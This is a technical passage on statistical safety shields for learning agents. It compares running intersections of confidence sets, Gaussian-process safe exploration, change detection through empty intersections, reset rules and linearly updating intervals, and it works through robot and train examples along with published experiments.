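In the aircraft task, the budget determined how much evidence the agent needed to infer that an intruder was cooperative, which allows a gentler manoeuvre. Each of the two signs of cooperation is wrong with probability 10⁻⁴ when the intruder is not cooperative. A budget of 10⁻⁷ therefore requires both signs, whose joint error probability is 10⁻⁸. The return rose from 6.6 at this budget to 8.9 at 10⁻³, where one sign is enough.

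The absence of crashes is weak evidence for such small error probabilities. Even if every episode had lasted only one step, the theorem would limit the chance of any crash in 400,000 steps to 4%. With a budget of 0.1 per episode, the train on even tracks crashed an average of 124 times during training, about as often as without a shield. With a budget of 10⁻³, the average was 0.3. The simulations followed the assumed noise and slope limits, so they do not show what happens when an expert gets these limits wrong.

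### A budget compared with a confidence sequence

A confidence sequence uses all the data at every update and can continue indefinitely. The budget method uses each measurement in only one cycle, so its bounds come from separate batches. The bounds are wider as a result, but keeping the tightest one helps much more than it does with pooled data.

Suppose the unknown quantity is constant, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the system makes 100 updates, each with 100 new measurements. With δ = 0.05 split equally across the updates, each upper bound lies 0.33 above the average of its batch. The lowest of the 100 averages will typically be about 0.25 below the true value, so the tightest bound is about 0.08 above the true value. A normal mixture that pools all 10,000 measurements has a half-width of 0.03.

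If the inference policy waits and makes a single update with all 10,000 measurements and the whole budget, it gets a tighter margin of 0.016, but the shield stays unchanged until then. The policy can also avoid running out of budget by using, say, half of what remains at each update, but the margin for the same amount of data then widens each time.

The logical proofs require only that the bounds are correct, so for a constant quantity they would work equally well with a confidence sequence. The slope of a track is harder because the best weights depend on the train's position, which depends on earlier measurements. The simple noise margin is not valid for weights chosen this way, and the ban on reuse avoids the problem.

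### Nested intervals for an unknown safety function

In safe exploration with Gaussian processes, an unknown function gives each state or setting a safety value, and the agent may visit only those whose value is above a threshold. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. After some measurements, it gives every input x a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near measured inputs. A kernel specifies how closely the values at different inputs are related.

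Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, apply this to an MDP in which the effect of every action is known and certain. At update t, they compute the interval

Q_t(s) = μ_{t−1}(s) ± √β_t · σ_{t−1}(s)

for each state s and intersect it with all earlier ones. A state counts as safe if the lower bound at some state already known to be safe, minus L for each unit of distance, is still above the threshold. Here L limits how fast the safety value can change.

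For example, suppose a corridor has positions one metre apart, the safety threshold is 0, and L = 0.1 per metre. If the interval at position 0 is 0.30 to 0.90, all positions up to 3 m away are safe. Suppose the next interval is 0.24 to 0.70. Used alone, it guarantees safety only up to 2 m away, so a robot at 3 m would be outside the safe set. Intersecting the two intervals gives 0.30 to 0.70, which keeps the robot's position in the safe set.

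These intervals can also widen without any new data nearby, because β_t grows with the number of measurements. Turchetta and colleagues use

β_t = 2B + 300 · γ_t · ln³(t/δ),

where B limits how irregular the function is and γ_t measures how much t observations can reveal about it. With δ = 0.05, the logarithmic factor alone widens an interval by about 70% between t = 10 and t = 100, if 2B is small by comparison. A shield based on Hoeffding intervals has no such problem, since the width for an action depends only on the attempts at that action.

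### Why the exploration proofs need growth

Intersecting the intervals ensures that the lower bounds never fall, so the safe set never shrinks. Turchetta and colleagues use this to prove that the agent can always return to its starting region. From a newly added state, a safe route leads back to the previous safe set, from there to the one before, and so on to the start. This works only if the states that earlier updates classified as safe are still in the safe set, because the later parts of the route pass through them.

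A safe set that only grows also limits how long exploration can take. The agent always measures the most uncertain state that might help to enlarge the set. As long as the set stays the same, the list of such states can only get shorter, because the upper bounds never rise. After a limited number of measurements, the uncertainty at every listed state is below a chosen accuracy. Then either the set gains a state or the agent has found everything it can safely reach at that accuracy. Since a state never leaves the set, it can be added only once, so the number of such rounds cannot exceed the number of safely reachable states.

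Sui and colleagues use the same argument for an algorithm that first expands the set of safe settings and then looks for the best one in it. They ran 564 trials over ten weeks to test it on spinal cord stimulation in a patient with paralysis. The algorithm never tried an unsafe stimulation pattern and eventually found patterns better than the physicians' best choice. Their analysis assumes that the patient's response stays the same throughout.

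### Practical versions often drop the intersection

Turchetta and colleagues tested their method on a simulated rover with a terrain model of Mars. In 525 iterations, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable part of a 120 by 70 metre area and attempted no unsafe move. But they used the newest intervals without intersecting them with earlier ones, and they fixed β at 2. Their formula then gives a half-width of 1.4 standard deviations, while the theorem requires more than 200·√γ_t standard deviations at t = 10 and δ = 0.05. They say they aimed for safety in each iteration, not in all of them jointly. The result is evidence that the method can work with much narrower intervals than the theorem requires, but neither the coverage theorem nor the proof of a safe return applies to this test.

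Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, made a similar choice when they tuned the flight controller of a small quadrotor. Their theory covers several safety functions at once and uses nested intervals, but their practical version uses only the newest interval for each function. They prove that this version remains safe if the intervals have time-uniform coverage, but say that full exploration of the safe region is then difficult to prove. In one experiment with 30 test flights, no setting fell below the safety threshold. The intervals extended two standard deviations either side of the mean throughout, which roughly limits the risk per flight.

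Berkenkamp and colleagues explain the practical version by saying that L is hard to choose and that a wrong value can make the method unsafe or too cautious. But a system without L can still intersect the intervals, which takes little memory on a finite set of inputs. Sui and colleagues also describe a version without L but do not specify whether it keeps the intersection.

### Taking the union of the safe sets

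Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a different rule to keep the safe sets from shrinking. At each update, they keep every setting already in the safe set and add any whose newest lower bound is above the threshold. The safety guarantee again relies on time-uniform coverage.

For a threshold shield in an MDP, taking the union of the permissions granted so far can be stricter than intersecting the confidence sets. The two rules give the same safe set when a method directly tests the lower bound of a single safety function. The intersected lower bound is then the highest one so far, so it passes the test exactly when at least one individual bound did.

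With several safety functions, the union can again be stricter than intersection, because a setting has to pass all the tests at the same update. Intersection also tightens the upper bounds, which the older methods use to decide where to measure next. Bottero and colleagues instead choose measurements by their expected information about whether other settings are safe, which they compute directly from the Gaussian process.

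### What differs from unknown transition probabilities

In the MDPs of Turchetta and colleagues, the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. A shield for an interval MDP is instead computed from known unsafe states and uncertain transition probabilities. An error in one probability can affect the computed risk of many states, since the recursion passes values from state to state.

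The coverage guarantees also rest on different assumptions. Intervals for a slip probability require only that each attempt is a new draw from the same distribution, but they give no information about an action the robot has never tried. Gaussian-process intervals also apply to untried inputs, so the safe set can expand into places the agent has not visited. But they assume that the safety function is regular enough for the chosen kernel. If it is not, the intervals may be wrong at many inputs at once.

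Fitting the kernel to the data during learning does not solve this. Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that the resulting intervals may no longer contain the true function, so they fix the kernel's parameters before the first flight. Feng and colleagues consider assumptions about kernels nearly impossible to check by experiment. Their method also needs prior knowledge, but in the form of physical limits, such as how quickly the slope of a track can change, which an engineer can compare with a survey of the line.

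## When an early confidence set was wrong

A single wrong confidence set permanently excludes the true transition probabilities from the running intersection B_k. The system cannot observe this exclusion because it does not know the true probabilities, but it can observe emptiness, when no probabilities remain in B_k.

### Exclusion without emptiness

If the environment's transition probabilities are fixed, an empty intersection proves that at least one confidence set excluded the true values, because otherwise the intersection would contain them. The faulty set may be an early one or the latest.

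The converse fails. If the upper bound on a slip probability is 0.0988 and the true value is 0.15, the interval from 0 to 0.0988 excludes the truth but is far from empty. Pace, Salvan and Sartori (2023), in *Confidence sequences with composite likelihoods*, put the two events in order. For a confidence sequence with error probability δ,

Pr(B_k becomes empty) ≤ Pr(B_k excludes the truth) ≤ δ.

They also simulated how often each event occurs, with 10,000 sequences of normally distributed data and 5,000 sequences of Poisson counts.

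| Data | Method | δ | Truth excluded | Intersection empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | mixture | 5% | 0.94% | 0.20% |
| Normal | mixture | 20% | 3.22% | 0.99% |
| Poisson | mixture | 5% | 3.34% | 0.08% |
| Poisson | mixture | 20% | 9.20% | 0.72% |
| Poisson | data splitting | 20% | 43.00% | 4.34% |

The mixtures' error rates stay well below δ, partly because the simulations ignored the first hundred or so observations. The splitting method in the last row estimates the parameter from one half of the data and builds the set from the other half. It has no proof of time-uniform coverage, and it excluded the true parameter more than twice as often as δ allows. In nine out of ten of the runs where it did so, the intersection never became empty, so checking for an empty intersection would have missed the error.

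An early confidence set can exclude the true value without the intersection of the sets becoming empty, because runs are finite. If the confidence sets shrink to the true value, then with unlimited data their intersection contains either only that value or nothing, so a wrong bound eventually produces an empty set, however small the error. But a small error takes a lot of data to detect, and a shield that blocks an action also prevents the learner from collecting data on it.

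### Errors that δ does not cover

The error probability δ covers only unlucky samples, which rarely produce large errors. In the example with five checks, the upper bound after 13 slips in 500 attempts was 0.0988. If the true slip probability is just above that bound, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of seeing 13 or fewer slips to 0.5%. If it is 0.15, the limit is about two in ten million. So when a bound is badly wrong, the cause is almost always that one of the assumptions behind the intervals has failed.

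The dynamics may have changed after the system computed the early confidence set, for example because a floor got wet or a robot's tyres wore down. In that case, the set was correct at first and became wrong later.

The model may also merge two different places into one state, such as the earlier floor tiles with slip probabilities of 0.02 and 0.14. If the robot at first spends 90% of its attempts on the safer tile, the merged slip rate is 0.032, and the upper bound after 1,000 attempts is about 0.083. If the robot then learns a route that uses only the slippery tile, the merged rate drifts above that bound to 0.14, even though the floor has not changed.

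A temporary fault in the records has the same effect, but a permanent one is harder to find. If the true slip probability is 0.15 and a sensor always misses half the slips, the recorded rate is 0.075. The upper bound falls to 0.10 after about 4,240 attempts, and the shield then permits the action. The intersection is unlikely ever to become empty, because the records are consistent with one another. An empty intersection can reveal a conflict between two periods of data but not an error that was present all along, such as one caused by merging tiles that the robot always visits in the same proportion.

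Finally, the transition graph may be wrong. If the modeller left out a transition that exists, B_0 already excludes the true transition probabilities. A single occurrence of that transition refutes the model, but its confidence interval may still include 0, since one occurrence in 500 attempts gives a Hoeffding lower bound of 0. The system should therefore check each observed transition against the graph directly.

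A transition can also disappear, for example when someone locks a door. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call an interval MDP stable if every interval has either a lower bound above 0 or an upper bound of 0. A stable model has the same possible transitions whichever probabilities one picks from the intervals. Once the interval for going through the open door has a positive lower bound, the running intersection keeps that bound after the door is locked, so the shield still treats the door as a usable exit.

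### The direction of the error

Exclusion does not always make a shield unsafe. In the earlier example with firm ground, an edge and a hazard, the intersection of two updates had a worst-case risk of 0.120, so a shield with θ = 0.125 permits the action. Here are two sets of true probabilities that this intersection excludes:

| | Firm ground | Edge | Hazard | True risk | Is the permission correct? |
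|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after intersection | 0.80–0.90 | 0.05–0.16 | 0.03–0.10 | | |
| Case A | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.038 | yes |
| Case B | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.150 | no |

In case A, the set no longer contains the true distribution but still contains worse ones. If this holds for every state and action when successor states are valued as in the shield's recursion, the worst-case safety values are still lower bounds on the true values, and every permission is correct. In case B, the true distribution is worse than every distribution left in the set.

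The shield therefore permits unsafe actions if an upper bound on a hazard is too low. Under the running intersection, an upper bound can fall but never rise, so later data cannot correct it. The same happens if a lower bound on a safe successor is too high, as with the locked door.

If the lower bound on a hazard is too high, the shield becomes too strict, because the upper bound cannot fall below the lower one without emptying the set. Suppose a robot with worn tyres slips 100 times in 400 attempts. The half-width from the five-check example gives a lower bound of 0.169. New tyres then reduce the slip probability to 0.05, but with θ = 0.10 the shield can never permit the fast action, however much more data the robot collects.

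The system is also more likely to detect a wrongly permitted action than a wrongly blocked one. The agent can keep taking the permitted action, and the resulting failures eventually empty the set. A blocked action produces no data, so the set stays nonempty and the action stays blocked. In the example with new tyres, the set would become empty after about 740 more attempts, but only if the operators arranged supervised trials.

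### A floor that becomes slippery

Suppose the fast action has a true slip rate of 0.026 and slips 13 times in the first 500 attempts. Then the floor gets wet and the rate rises to 0.15. The table uses average slip counts after the change, with the half-width √(ln 200 / (2n)) from the example with five checks. The threshold is again θ = 0.10.

| Attempts | Slips | Latest interval | Permitted? | Running intersection | Permitted? |
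|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13 | 0–0.0988 | yes | 0–0.0988 | yes |
| 520 | 16 | 0–0.1021 | no | 0–0.0988 | yes |
| 1,000 | 88 | 0.0365–0.1395 | no | 0.0365–0.0988 | yes |
| 2,000 | 238 | 0.0826–0.1554 | no | 0.0826–0.0988 | yes |
| 2,900 | 373 | 0.0984–0.1588 | no | 0.0984–0.0988 | yes |
| 2,940 | 379 | 0.0989–0.1589 | no | empty | |

A shield that uses the latest interval alone revokes the fast action within about 10 attempts of the change. A shield that uses the running intersection permits it until the set becomes empty near attempt 2,930, and by then the robot has slipped about 365 more times. Shortly before the set becomes empty, it is only 0.0004 wide, so an operator who looked only at its width would conclude that the estimate of the slip probability was almost exact.

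A normal mixture tuned for 500 attempts, which allows a check after every attempt, gives a similar result. With δ = 0.05, the set becomes empty near attempt 2,520.

Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the rate rises only to 0.12, the set becomes empty near attempt 9,800, after about 1,120 further slips. The risk per attempt is lower than at 0.15, but the robot slips three times as many times before the data contradict the old bound.

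The latest interval is also wrong about the current rate. Its upper bound is below 0.15 between the change and about attempt 1,450. It pools old and new attempts, so it estimates their average. Similarly, one of the constructions in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* covers a weighted average of all the means so far when the mean drifts. This average changes with each update, so there may be no single value for the intersection to contain. For this reason, Howard and colleagues consider intervals without intersection more sensible when the quantity changes.

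### Two ways for intervals to become empty

For an interval MDP, Bahmani and colleagues require two conditions for each state and action. Every lower bound must be at most its upper bound, and the bounds must satisfy

sum of the lower bounds ≤ 1 ≤ sum of the upper bounds.

If either condition fails, no probability distribution fits the intervals. In the robot example, the lower bound on the slip probability rose above the upper bound.

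With three or more successors, the set can be empty even when every interval is nonempty. Suppose three updates use separate batches of data, and every interval has a half-width of 0.05.

| Successor | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ground | 0.62–0.72 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Edge | 0.07–0.17 | 0.16–0.26 | 0.07–0.17 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Hazard | 0.16–0.26 | 0.07–0.17 | 0.07–0.17 | 0.16–0.17 |
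| **Sum of lower bounds** | **0.85** | **0.85** | **0.85** | **1.03** |

The three probabilities would have to add up to at least 1.03, even though no bounds have crossed. Any two of the updates have distributions in common, so comparing them in pairs would not reveal the problem.

*Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives a geometric picture of such models. The intervals form a box, and the condition that the probabilities sum to 1 defines a plane. The possible distributions are the points of the plane inside the box. In the example, the box still has volume, but the plane no longer passes through it.

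Research on interval models treats this as the consistency problem, which is to decide whether any ordinary model satisfies all the bounds. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) gives the same two causes of failure for models without actions, and adds that the second matters only in states the process can reach. For a shield, an empty set in an unreachable state is also harmless in itself, but it is still evidence of bad data or a bad model.

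### The check that a solver needs

The growth theorem and the usual algorithms assume that B_k is nonempty. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen et al., 2024) includes this assumption in its definition of an uncertainty set. A shield that uses the running intersection has to check that B_k is nonempty.

By convention, the minimum over an empty set is plus infinity, so any action whose confidence set is empty would pass the threshold test Q_h(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ for every θ. In other words, a shield that permits an action when every remaining distribution is safe enough also permits an action for which no distributions remain.

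Software usually does something less obvious. The standard algorithm for intervals, as the survey prints it, hands out the probability that remains after the lower bounds without testing for emptiness. In the example with three batches, the lower bounds add up to 1.03, so the "remaining" probability is −0.03. The algorithm adds this negative amount to the hazard and returns

0.71 for firm ground, 0.16 for the edge and 0.13 for the hazard.

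The hazard's probability is below its lower bound of 0.16, even though these numbers add up to 1 like an ordinary distribution. With values of 1, 0.8 and 0 for the three successors, the computed risk is 0.162. The worst-case risks from each of the three updates alone are 0.284, 0.212 and 0.194. At θ = 0.17, the shield would permit an action that it would block under any one of the updates alone.

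When the bounds on the slip probability have crossed, the outcome depends on rounding. In exact arithmetic, the algorithm gives the slip its upper bound and then runs past the end of the list of successors. A tiny rounding error can stop it one step earlier, in which case it returns the old upper bound of 0.0988 as the worst-case risk. The shield would then go on permitting the fast action.

The remedy is to test both conditions for every state and action before each recomputation. This takes one pass through the bounds, which is less work than a single step of the recursion. If a set is empty, the system must report an error instead of computing a value.

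For intersections of L1 balls, the test is a linear program. Replacing the balls with the intervals that enclose them makes the test easy but can delay the alarm, because with four or more successors, two balls can be disjoint while their enclosing intervals still have distributions in common.

### Emptiness as an alarm for change

Bad luck seldom empties the intersection, so Howard and colleagues regard drift as the likely explanation when the intersection is empty. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) use this idea to detect change. They compute a confidence sequence from a stream of data and raise an alarm as soon as two of its sets have no value in common. For intervals around a single number, this happens exactly when the running intersection becomes empty.

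If nothing changes, the probability that the method ever raises an alarm is at most δ. A system that already uses a running intersection can therefore detect changes with no extra statistics.

Detection is guaranteed only with enough data from before the change. The confidence set must already be narrower than the size of the change when the change happens. Otherwise the old data may be compatible with the new value. With only one earlier observation, no method could detect the change. For the robot, the change is 0.15 − 0.026 = 0.124. The normal mixture tuned for 500 attempts has a full width of 0.136 after 500 attempts, so the guarantee does not yet apply, although the set does become empty with average counts. The width falls below 0.124 after about 600 attempts.

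A long history also causes delay, because old observations keep the pooled average low. Shekhar and Ramdas show that for large T the delay grows roughly with the square root of T. The next table repeats the robot example with different numbers of attempts before the floor gets wet. Each entry is the number of attempts after the change, again using average counts and the half-width from the five-check example.

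| Attempts before the change | Latest interval alone revokes the action | Running intersection becomes empty | New data alone contradict the old bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 | 2,430 | 1,010 |
| 2,000 | 1,140 | 2,010 | 350 |
| 8,000 | 7,750 | 2,990 | 240 |
| 32,000 | 38,700 | 5,270 | 200 |

The latest interval reacts much faster than the intersection when the history is short, but more slowly when it is long. After 8,000 attempts on a dry floor, a shield that uses only the latest interval permits the fast action for another 7,750 attempts, while the running intersection is empty after 2,990. The intersection helps only if the system checks whether it is empty and, if so, stops permitting the action.

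The last column shows how much the old data slow detection. It counts the attempts needed after the change before a second interval, built only from those attempts, lies entirely above the old upper bound. A longer history tightens the old bound, so the conflict appears sooner. In practice, nobody knows when the change occurred, so it is unclear where the second interval should start.

Shekhar and Ramdas solve this by building a second confidence sequence backwards from the newest observation and raising an alarm when the forward and backward sequences have no value in common. The bound on the expected delay no longer grows with T, but false alarms are no longer rare over an unlimited run. If nothing changes, the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2 observations, where α is the error probability of each sequence. Running confidence sequences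 in both directions is typically possible only if the observations are independent.

*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives a simpler scheme that avoids the backward sequences. The scheme starts a new forward confidence sequence with every observation, keeps all the earlier ones running, and raises an alarm when the intersection of all the sequences is empty. One of the sequences begins right after the change, so it contains only new data, as in the last column of the table.

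The average run length of this scheme is at least 1/α, about twice the earlier bound. This follows because each sequence misses the true value with probability at most α, whatever happened before it started. If the scheme starts τ sequences before its first alarm, the expected number that are wrong at that point is at most α times the expected value of τ. A false alarm requires at least one wrong sequence, so the expected value of τ is at least 1/α.

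The same counting argument works for a whole model. At each step, the agent tries one action in one state, which starts one new confidence sequence for that action's successors. The first false alarm anywhere in the model therefore comes after at least 1/α steps on average, however many states there are. With α = 0.0001, that is at least 10,000 steps.

The shield should continue to base its permissions on one of these sequences, with error probability δ, and use the others only as alarms. The chance that at least one sequence has excluded the truth grows with the number of sequences, and if the shield used the intersection of them all, a single wrong upper bound could permit an unsafe action.

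Operators can keep the probability of any false alarm below α by giving the nth confidence sequence an error probability of 6α/(π²n²). Shekhar and Ramdas note that, for most confidence sequences, the detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time of change, T, so it has no upper limit.

They also treat the case where the old value is known to lie in a given set. The scheme then needs no data from before the change and raises an alarm when the confidence sequences rule out the entire set. For a shield, the natural set is the slip probabilities at which the action is acceptable, here 0 to 0.10. An alarm then means that some stretch of recent attempts is incompatible with every acceptable slip probability. An increase from 0.026 to 0.08 would trigger an alarm only by chance, and the permission would still be correct.

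## Resetting the sets or letting intervals widen again

When the running intersection is empty or an alarm signals a change, the shield needs a rule for what to permit next. Keeping the old set may preserve unsafe permissions, but dropping it revokes permissions that may have been correct.

### Keeping the last nonempty set

The system could return to the last nonempty set and ignore any data that contradict it, so the permitted actions would never shrink. In the slippery floor example, that set runs from 0.0984 to 0.0988. With θ = 0.10, the shield would permit the fast action forever, although the robot now slips in 15% of its attempts. More data could not correct the mistake, because the system would ignore every later interval for conflicting with the old set.

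This rule does little harm if the environment is fixed and the conflict comes from an unlucky sample, because the true value then usually lies just outside the set. But the system cannot distinguish that case from a change in the environment, such as a wet floor. An empty intersection is evidence that the shield's permissions are unreliable, in which case their growth is not worth preserving.

### Resetting

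A reset discards the old bounds and starts again. Howard and colleagues attribute this rule to Ramesh Johari and colleagues (2017), who used it in software that compares two versions of a web page. The software estimates the difference between the versions' conversion rates (the shares of visitors who click or buy) and intersects the confidence intervals for this difference.

The patent *Implementing a reset policy during a sequential variation test of content* (Pekelis, Johari and Walsh, 2017) describes software that resets as soon as the observed difference leaves the intersected interval, which can happen long before the intersection becomes empty. In the robot example, the pooled slip rate passes the old upper bound of 0.0988 about 710 attempts after the floor gets wet, but the intersection becomes empty only after 2,430. Resetting at the earlier point would avoid about 260 slips.

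The earlier trigger is weaker evidence of an error. If the true slip probability were 0.098, just below the bound, the estimate could cross the bound by chance while every interval was still correct. The probability of such a false reset can therefore exceed δ.

The patent contains two versions of the reset. In one of its claims, the software computes the new interval only from data collected after the reset. In the detailed description, it keeps all the data and drops only the intersection with earlier intervals. Optimizely, which owns the patent, says in its user guide that the software retains the earlier data, which fits the second version. The guide gives the example of a promotion that runs only in July. If the experiment continues into August, conclusions based on July's data no longer apply. Optimizely reports that conditions change during about 4% of experiments.

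The two versions differ in how soon the shield permits actions and in which probabilities their intervals describe. If the robot's system resets its interval 710 attempts after the change and keeps all its data, the new interval runs from about 0.052 to 0.146. The shield revokes the fast action, but the interval still excludes the current slip probability of 0.15 because it describes the average slip probability over dry and wet floors. If the system discards the old data, the new interval runs from 0 to 1. Even a robot that never slipped again would then need 265 new attempts before the shield permitted the fast action, using the half-width from the five-check example.

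Howard and colleagues object that a reset can turn a very precise estimate into almost no knowledge after a single observation. An experimenter would find this hard to interpret, and the estimate just before the reset may be misleading. The robot's interval shows both problems. It is 0.0004 wide and far from the truth just before it becomes empty, and it covers every possible probability after a full reset.

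They therefore prefer not to intersect the intervals when the quantity may change. They also cite an argument by Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull (1989) that an estimate should depend only on the sufficient statistic, which for the slip probability is the number of attempts and the number of slips. But a running intersection also depends on the order of the slips. Two robots with 48 slips in 1,000 attempts can have different upper bounds because one happened to slip less often early on.

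This argument is weaker for a shield in a fixed environment. A shield decides what an agent may do, and a stable decision is useful even if it depends on the order of the data. The objection to resets matters more here, because when the shield abruptly loses precision, the agent also abruptly loses permissions.

Every reset rule needs a confidence sequence. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) notes that the intersection of ordinary confidence sets, each valid at one fixed sample size, is certain to converge to the empty set. A system that intersected such sets after every attempt would eventually reset even if nothing had changed.

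### Using only the latest set

A system can also keep the confidence sequence and compute each shield from its latest set C_k alone. If the true probabilities are fixed, this gives the same safety guarantee as the running intersection. The system loses only some precision and the guarantee that the shield never becomes less permissive, and a single wrong interval no longer constrains every later one.

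After a change, however, the latest set can still be wrong for thousands of attempts, because it pools old and new data.

*Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* shows how to intersect sets when the mean drifts. Each set constrains the whole history of means instead of a single value. A set computed after 500 observations limits the first 500 means but not the later ones, so the intersection remains valid with the same coverage. However, an old upper bound provides no information about today's risk unless the engineers also know how fast the probability can change, just as the limit on the slope let the train reuse old measurements.

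### Intervals that can widen

Suilen and colleagues treat earlier knowledge in their linearly updating intervals as if it came from a limited number of attempts. Each transition has an interval from l to u and two strengths, n₁ ≤ n₂, which are the smallest and largest numbers of attempts that the interval might represent.

Suppose N new attempts include k slips, so the new slip rate is f = k/N. The system updates each bound by the formula

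new bound = (n · old bound + k) / (n + N),

where n is one of the two strengths. This is a weighted average of the old bound and the new slip rate. The system chooses n as follows:

- For the upper bound, it uses n₂ if f ≤ u and n₁ if f > u.
- For the lower bound, it uses n₂ if f ≥ l and n₁ if f < l.

It then adds N to both strengths. If f lies between the bounds, the data are consistent with the prior interval, and both bounds move towards f at the same rate. If f lies outside them, there is a prior-data conflict, and the bound nearer to f is updated with the smaller strength. This makes that bound move further, which can widen the interval.

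The table starts from an interval of 0.020 to 0.040 with strengths 20 and 30, and adds 25 attempts.

| Slips in 25 attempts | New slip rate | Data and prior | New interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | agree | 0.029–0.040 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.16 | conflict | 0.084–0.107 | 0.023 |

In the second case, the upper bound, computed with the smaller strength, rises to (20 · 0.040 + 4)/45 ≈ 0.107, and the lower bound is (30 · 0.020 + 4)/55 ≈ 0.084. A shield with θ = 0.10 would immediately revoke the fast action.

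The formulas in Suilen and colleagues and in Brorholt and colleagues use a slightly different test, in which a conflict at any successor changes the strength for all of them. With only two successors, both bounds then use the smaller strength, so the interval in the second row would become 0.098–0.107, moving without widening. Testing each bound separately, as above, fits Suilen and colleagues' description of intervals that grow after a conflict.

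### Why these intervals never become empty

Suilen and colleagues prove that if the intervals for a state and action contain at least one probability distribution before an update, they also contain one afterwards. Intervals can contain a distribution only if their lower bounds add up to at most 1 and their upper bounds to at least 1.

To see why, first update all the lower bounds with the same strength n. If their old sum was L ≤ 1, their new sum is

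(n · L + N) / (n + N) ≤ 1,

because the new counts add up to N. When the system tests each bound separately, it always picks the strength that gives the lower result, so the actual sum can only be smaller. The same argument in reverse shows that the upper bounds add up to at least 1.

A second theorem states that lower bounds above 0 stay above 0. The shield therefore never treats a possible transition as impossible, and there is always a distribution from which to compute the worst case. Conflicting data move the intervals instead of emptying them, so there is no empty intersection to signal the conflict.

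### No guarantee with finite data

If the environment does not change, linearly updating intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of attempts goes to infinity. But an interval is not guaranteed to contain the true probability after any finite number of attempts.

The shortfall can be large. In the experiments of Suilen and colleagues, the intervals start at 0.0001 to 0.9999 with strengths 5 and 10. If the system then processes n attempts with m slips in one update, and the observed slip rate lies inside the starting interval, the result is approximately

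m/(n + 10) to (m + 10)/(n + 10).

After n attempts, the interval's width is about 10/(n + 10), so it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the estimate's random error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The interval therefore becomes too narrow to cover the error reliably. With a true slip probability of 0.05, it contains that value about 46% of the time after 1,000 attempts and about 18% after 10,000.

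Intersecting these intervals would soon exclude the true value, and the intersection could become empty even in a fixed environment. A system that uses these intervals therefore has to be able to revoke permissions.

### The experiment with a changing environment

Large strengths also slow the response to a change. Suppose the robot starts with the same prior and slips 13 times in 500 attempts on a dry floor. Its interval is then 0.025 to 0.045, with strengths of 505 and 510. If the slip probability rises to 0.15, the upper bound passes 0.10 only after about 555 more attempts. A conflict barely widens the interval because the two strengths are so similar.

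For environments that may change, Suilen and colleagues limit the strengths to a maximum. With a maximum of 30, for example, the earlier interval never counts for more than 30 attempts, so a few dozen new attempts can move it a long way. They say this trades some speed of convergence for adaptability. The limited intervals also react more strongly to chance. With strengths of 20 and 30 and a true slip probability of 0.05, a batch of 20 attempts without a slip, which occurs 36% of the time, would change a correct interval of 0.04–0.06 to 0.020–0.036.

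They tested the method in 2022 on a chain of 30 states, where an agent has to reach the end at the lowest cost. One action moves the agent to the next state with probability 0.95 and back to the start with probability 0.05, a second action reverses these probabilities, and a third gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. After 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 runs, they swapped the transition probabilities so that the opposite action became the best.

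They compared linearly updating intervals with point estimates and UCRL2, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that explores by assuming favourable probabilities. Both of these methods also limited the weight of their priors. They tried strength limits of 20–30 and 200–300, as well as no limit. Only linearly updating intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the change, and lower limits made adaptation faster. They left out Hoeffding intervals because their guarantee assumes a fixed distribution.

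Another experiment on the chain shows the value of recovering from a bad estimate even when the environment doesn't change. Policies based on linearly updating and Hoeffding intervals chose wrong actions after about five runs, probably because of unlucky samples, but recovered within about 100 runs. UCRL2 made similar mistakes after about 1,000 runs and needed more than 100,000 to recover.

These experiments measured how policies performed without a shield. They show that widening intervals can help an agent adapt, but not how many unsafe actions a shield would permit while the intervals adjust. Brorholt and colleagues applied the same intervals to shielding in 2026, but assumed a fixed environment. Their update formula does not limit the strengths. Change detectors based on confidence sequences, such as those of Shekhar and Ramdas, instead separate the detection of a change from the estimate.

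### Adaptive shields in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues combine estimation, shielding and reinforcement learning in one loop:

1. After every u episodes, the system estimates the transition probabilities from all the data so far and recomputes the shield.
2. At each step, the agent takes a random action with probability 0.05. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those the shield permits.
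3. The system records the transition and updates the agent's estimates by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state.

The system uses linearly updating intervals (the default), Hoeffding intervals or point estimates, and never intersects new estimates with earlier ones. The other defaults are θ = 0.05, a lookahead of 100 steps and an update every 1,000 episodes. The experiments covered 21 configurations, each repeated 100 times.

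| Environment | States | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | keep a vertical distance from another plane, which changes altitude at random |
| Antlion | 400 | walk around a predator to a goal without slipping towards it |
| Sinkholes | 400 | reach one of several goals while avoiding holes |
| Crossroads | 202 | choose a safe road or a more rewarding but risky one, then follow it for 100 steps |
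| Gravity | 2,000 | visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing |

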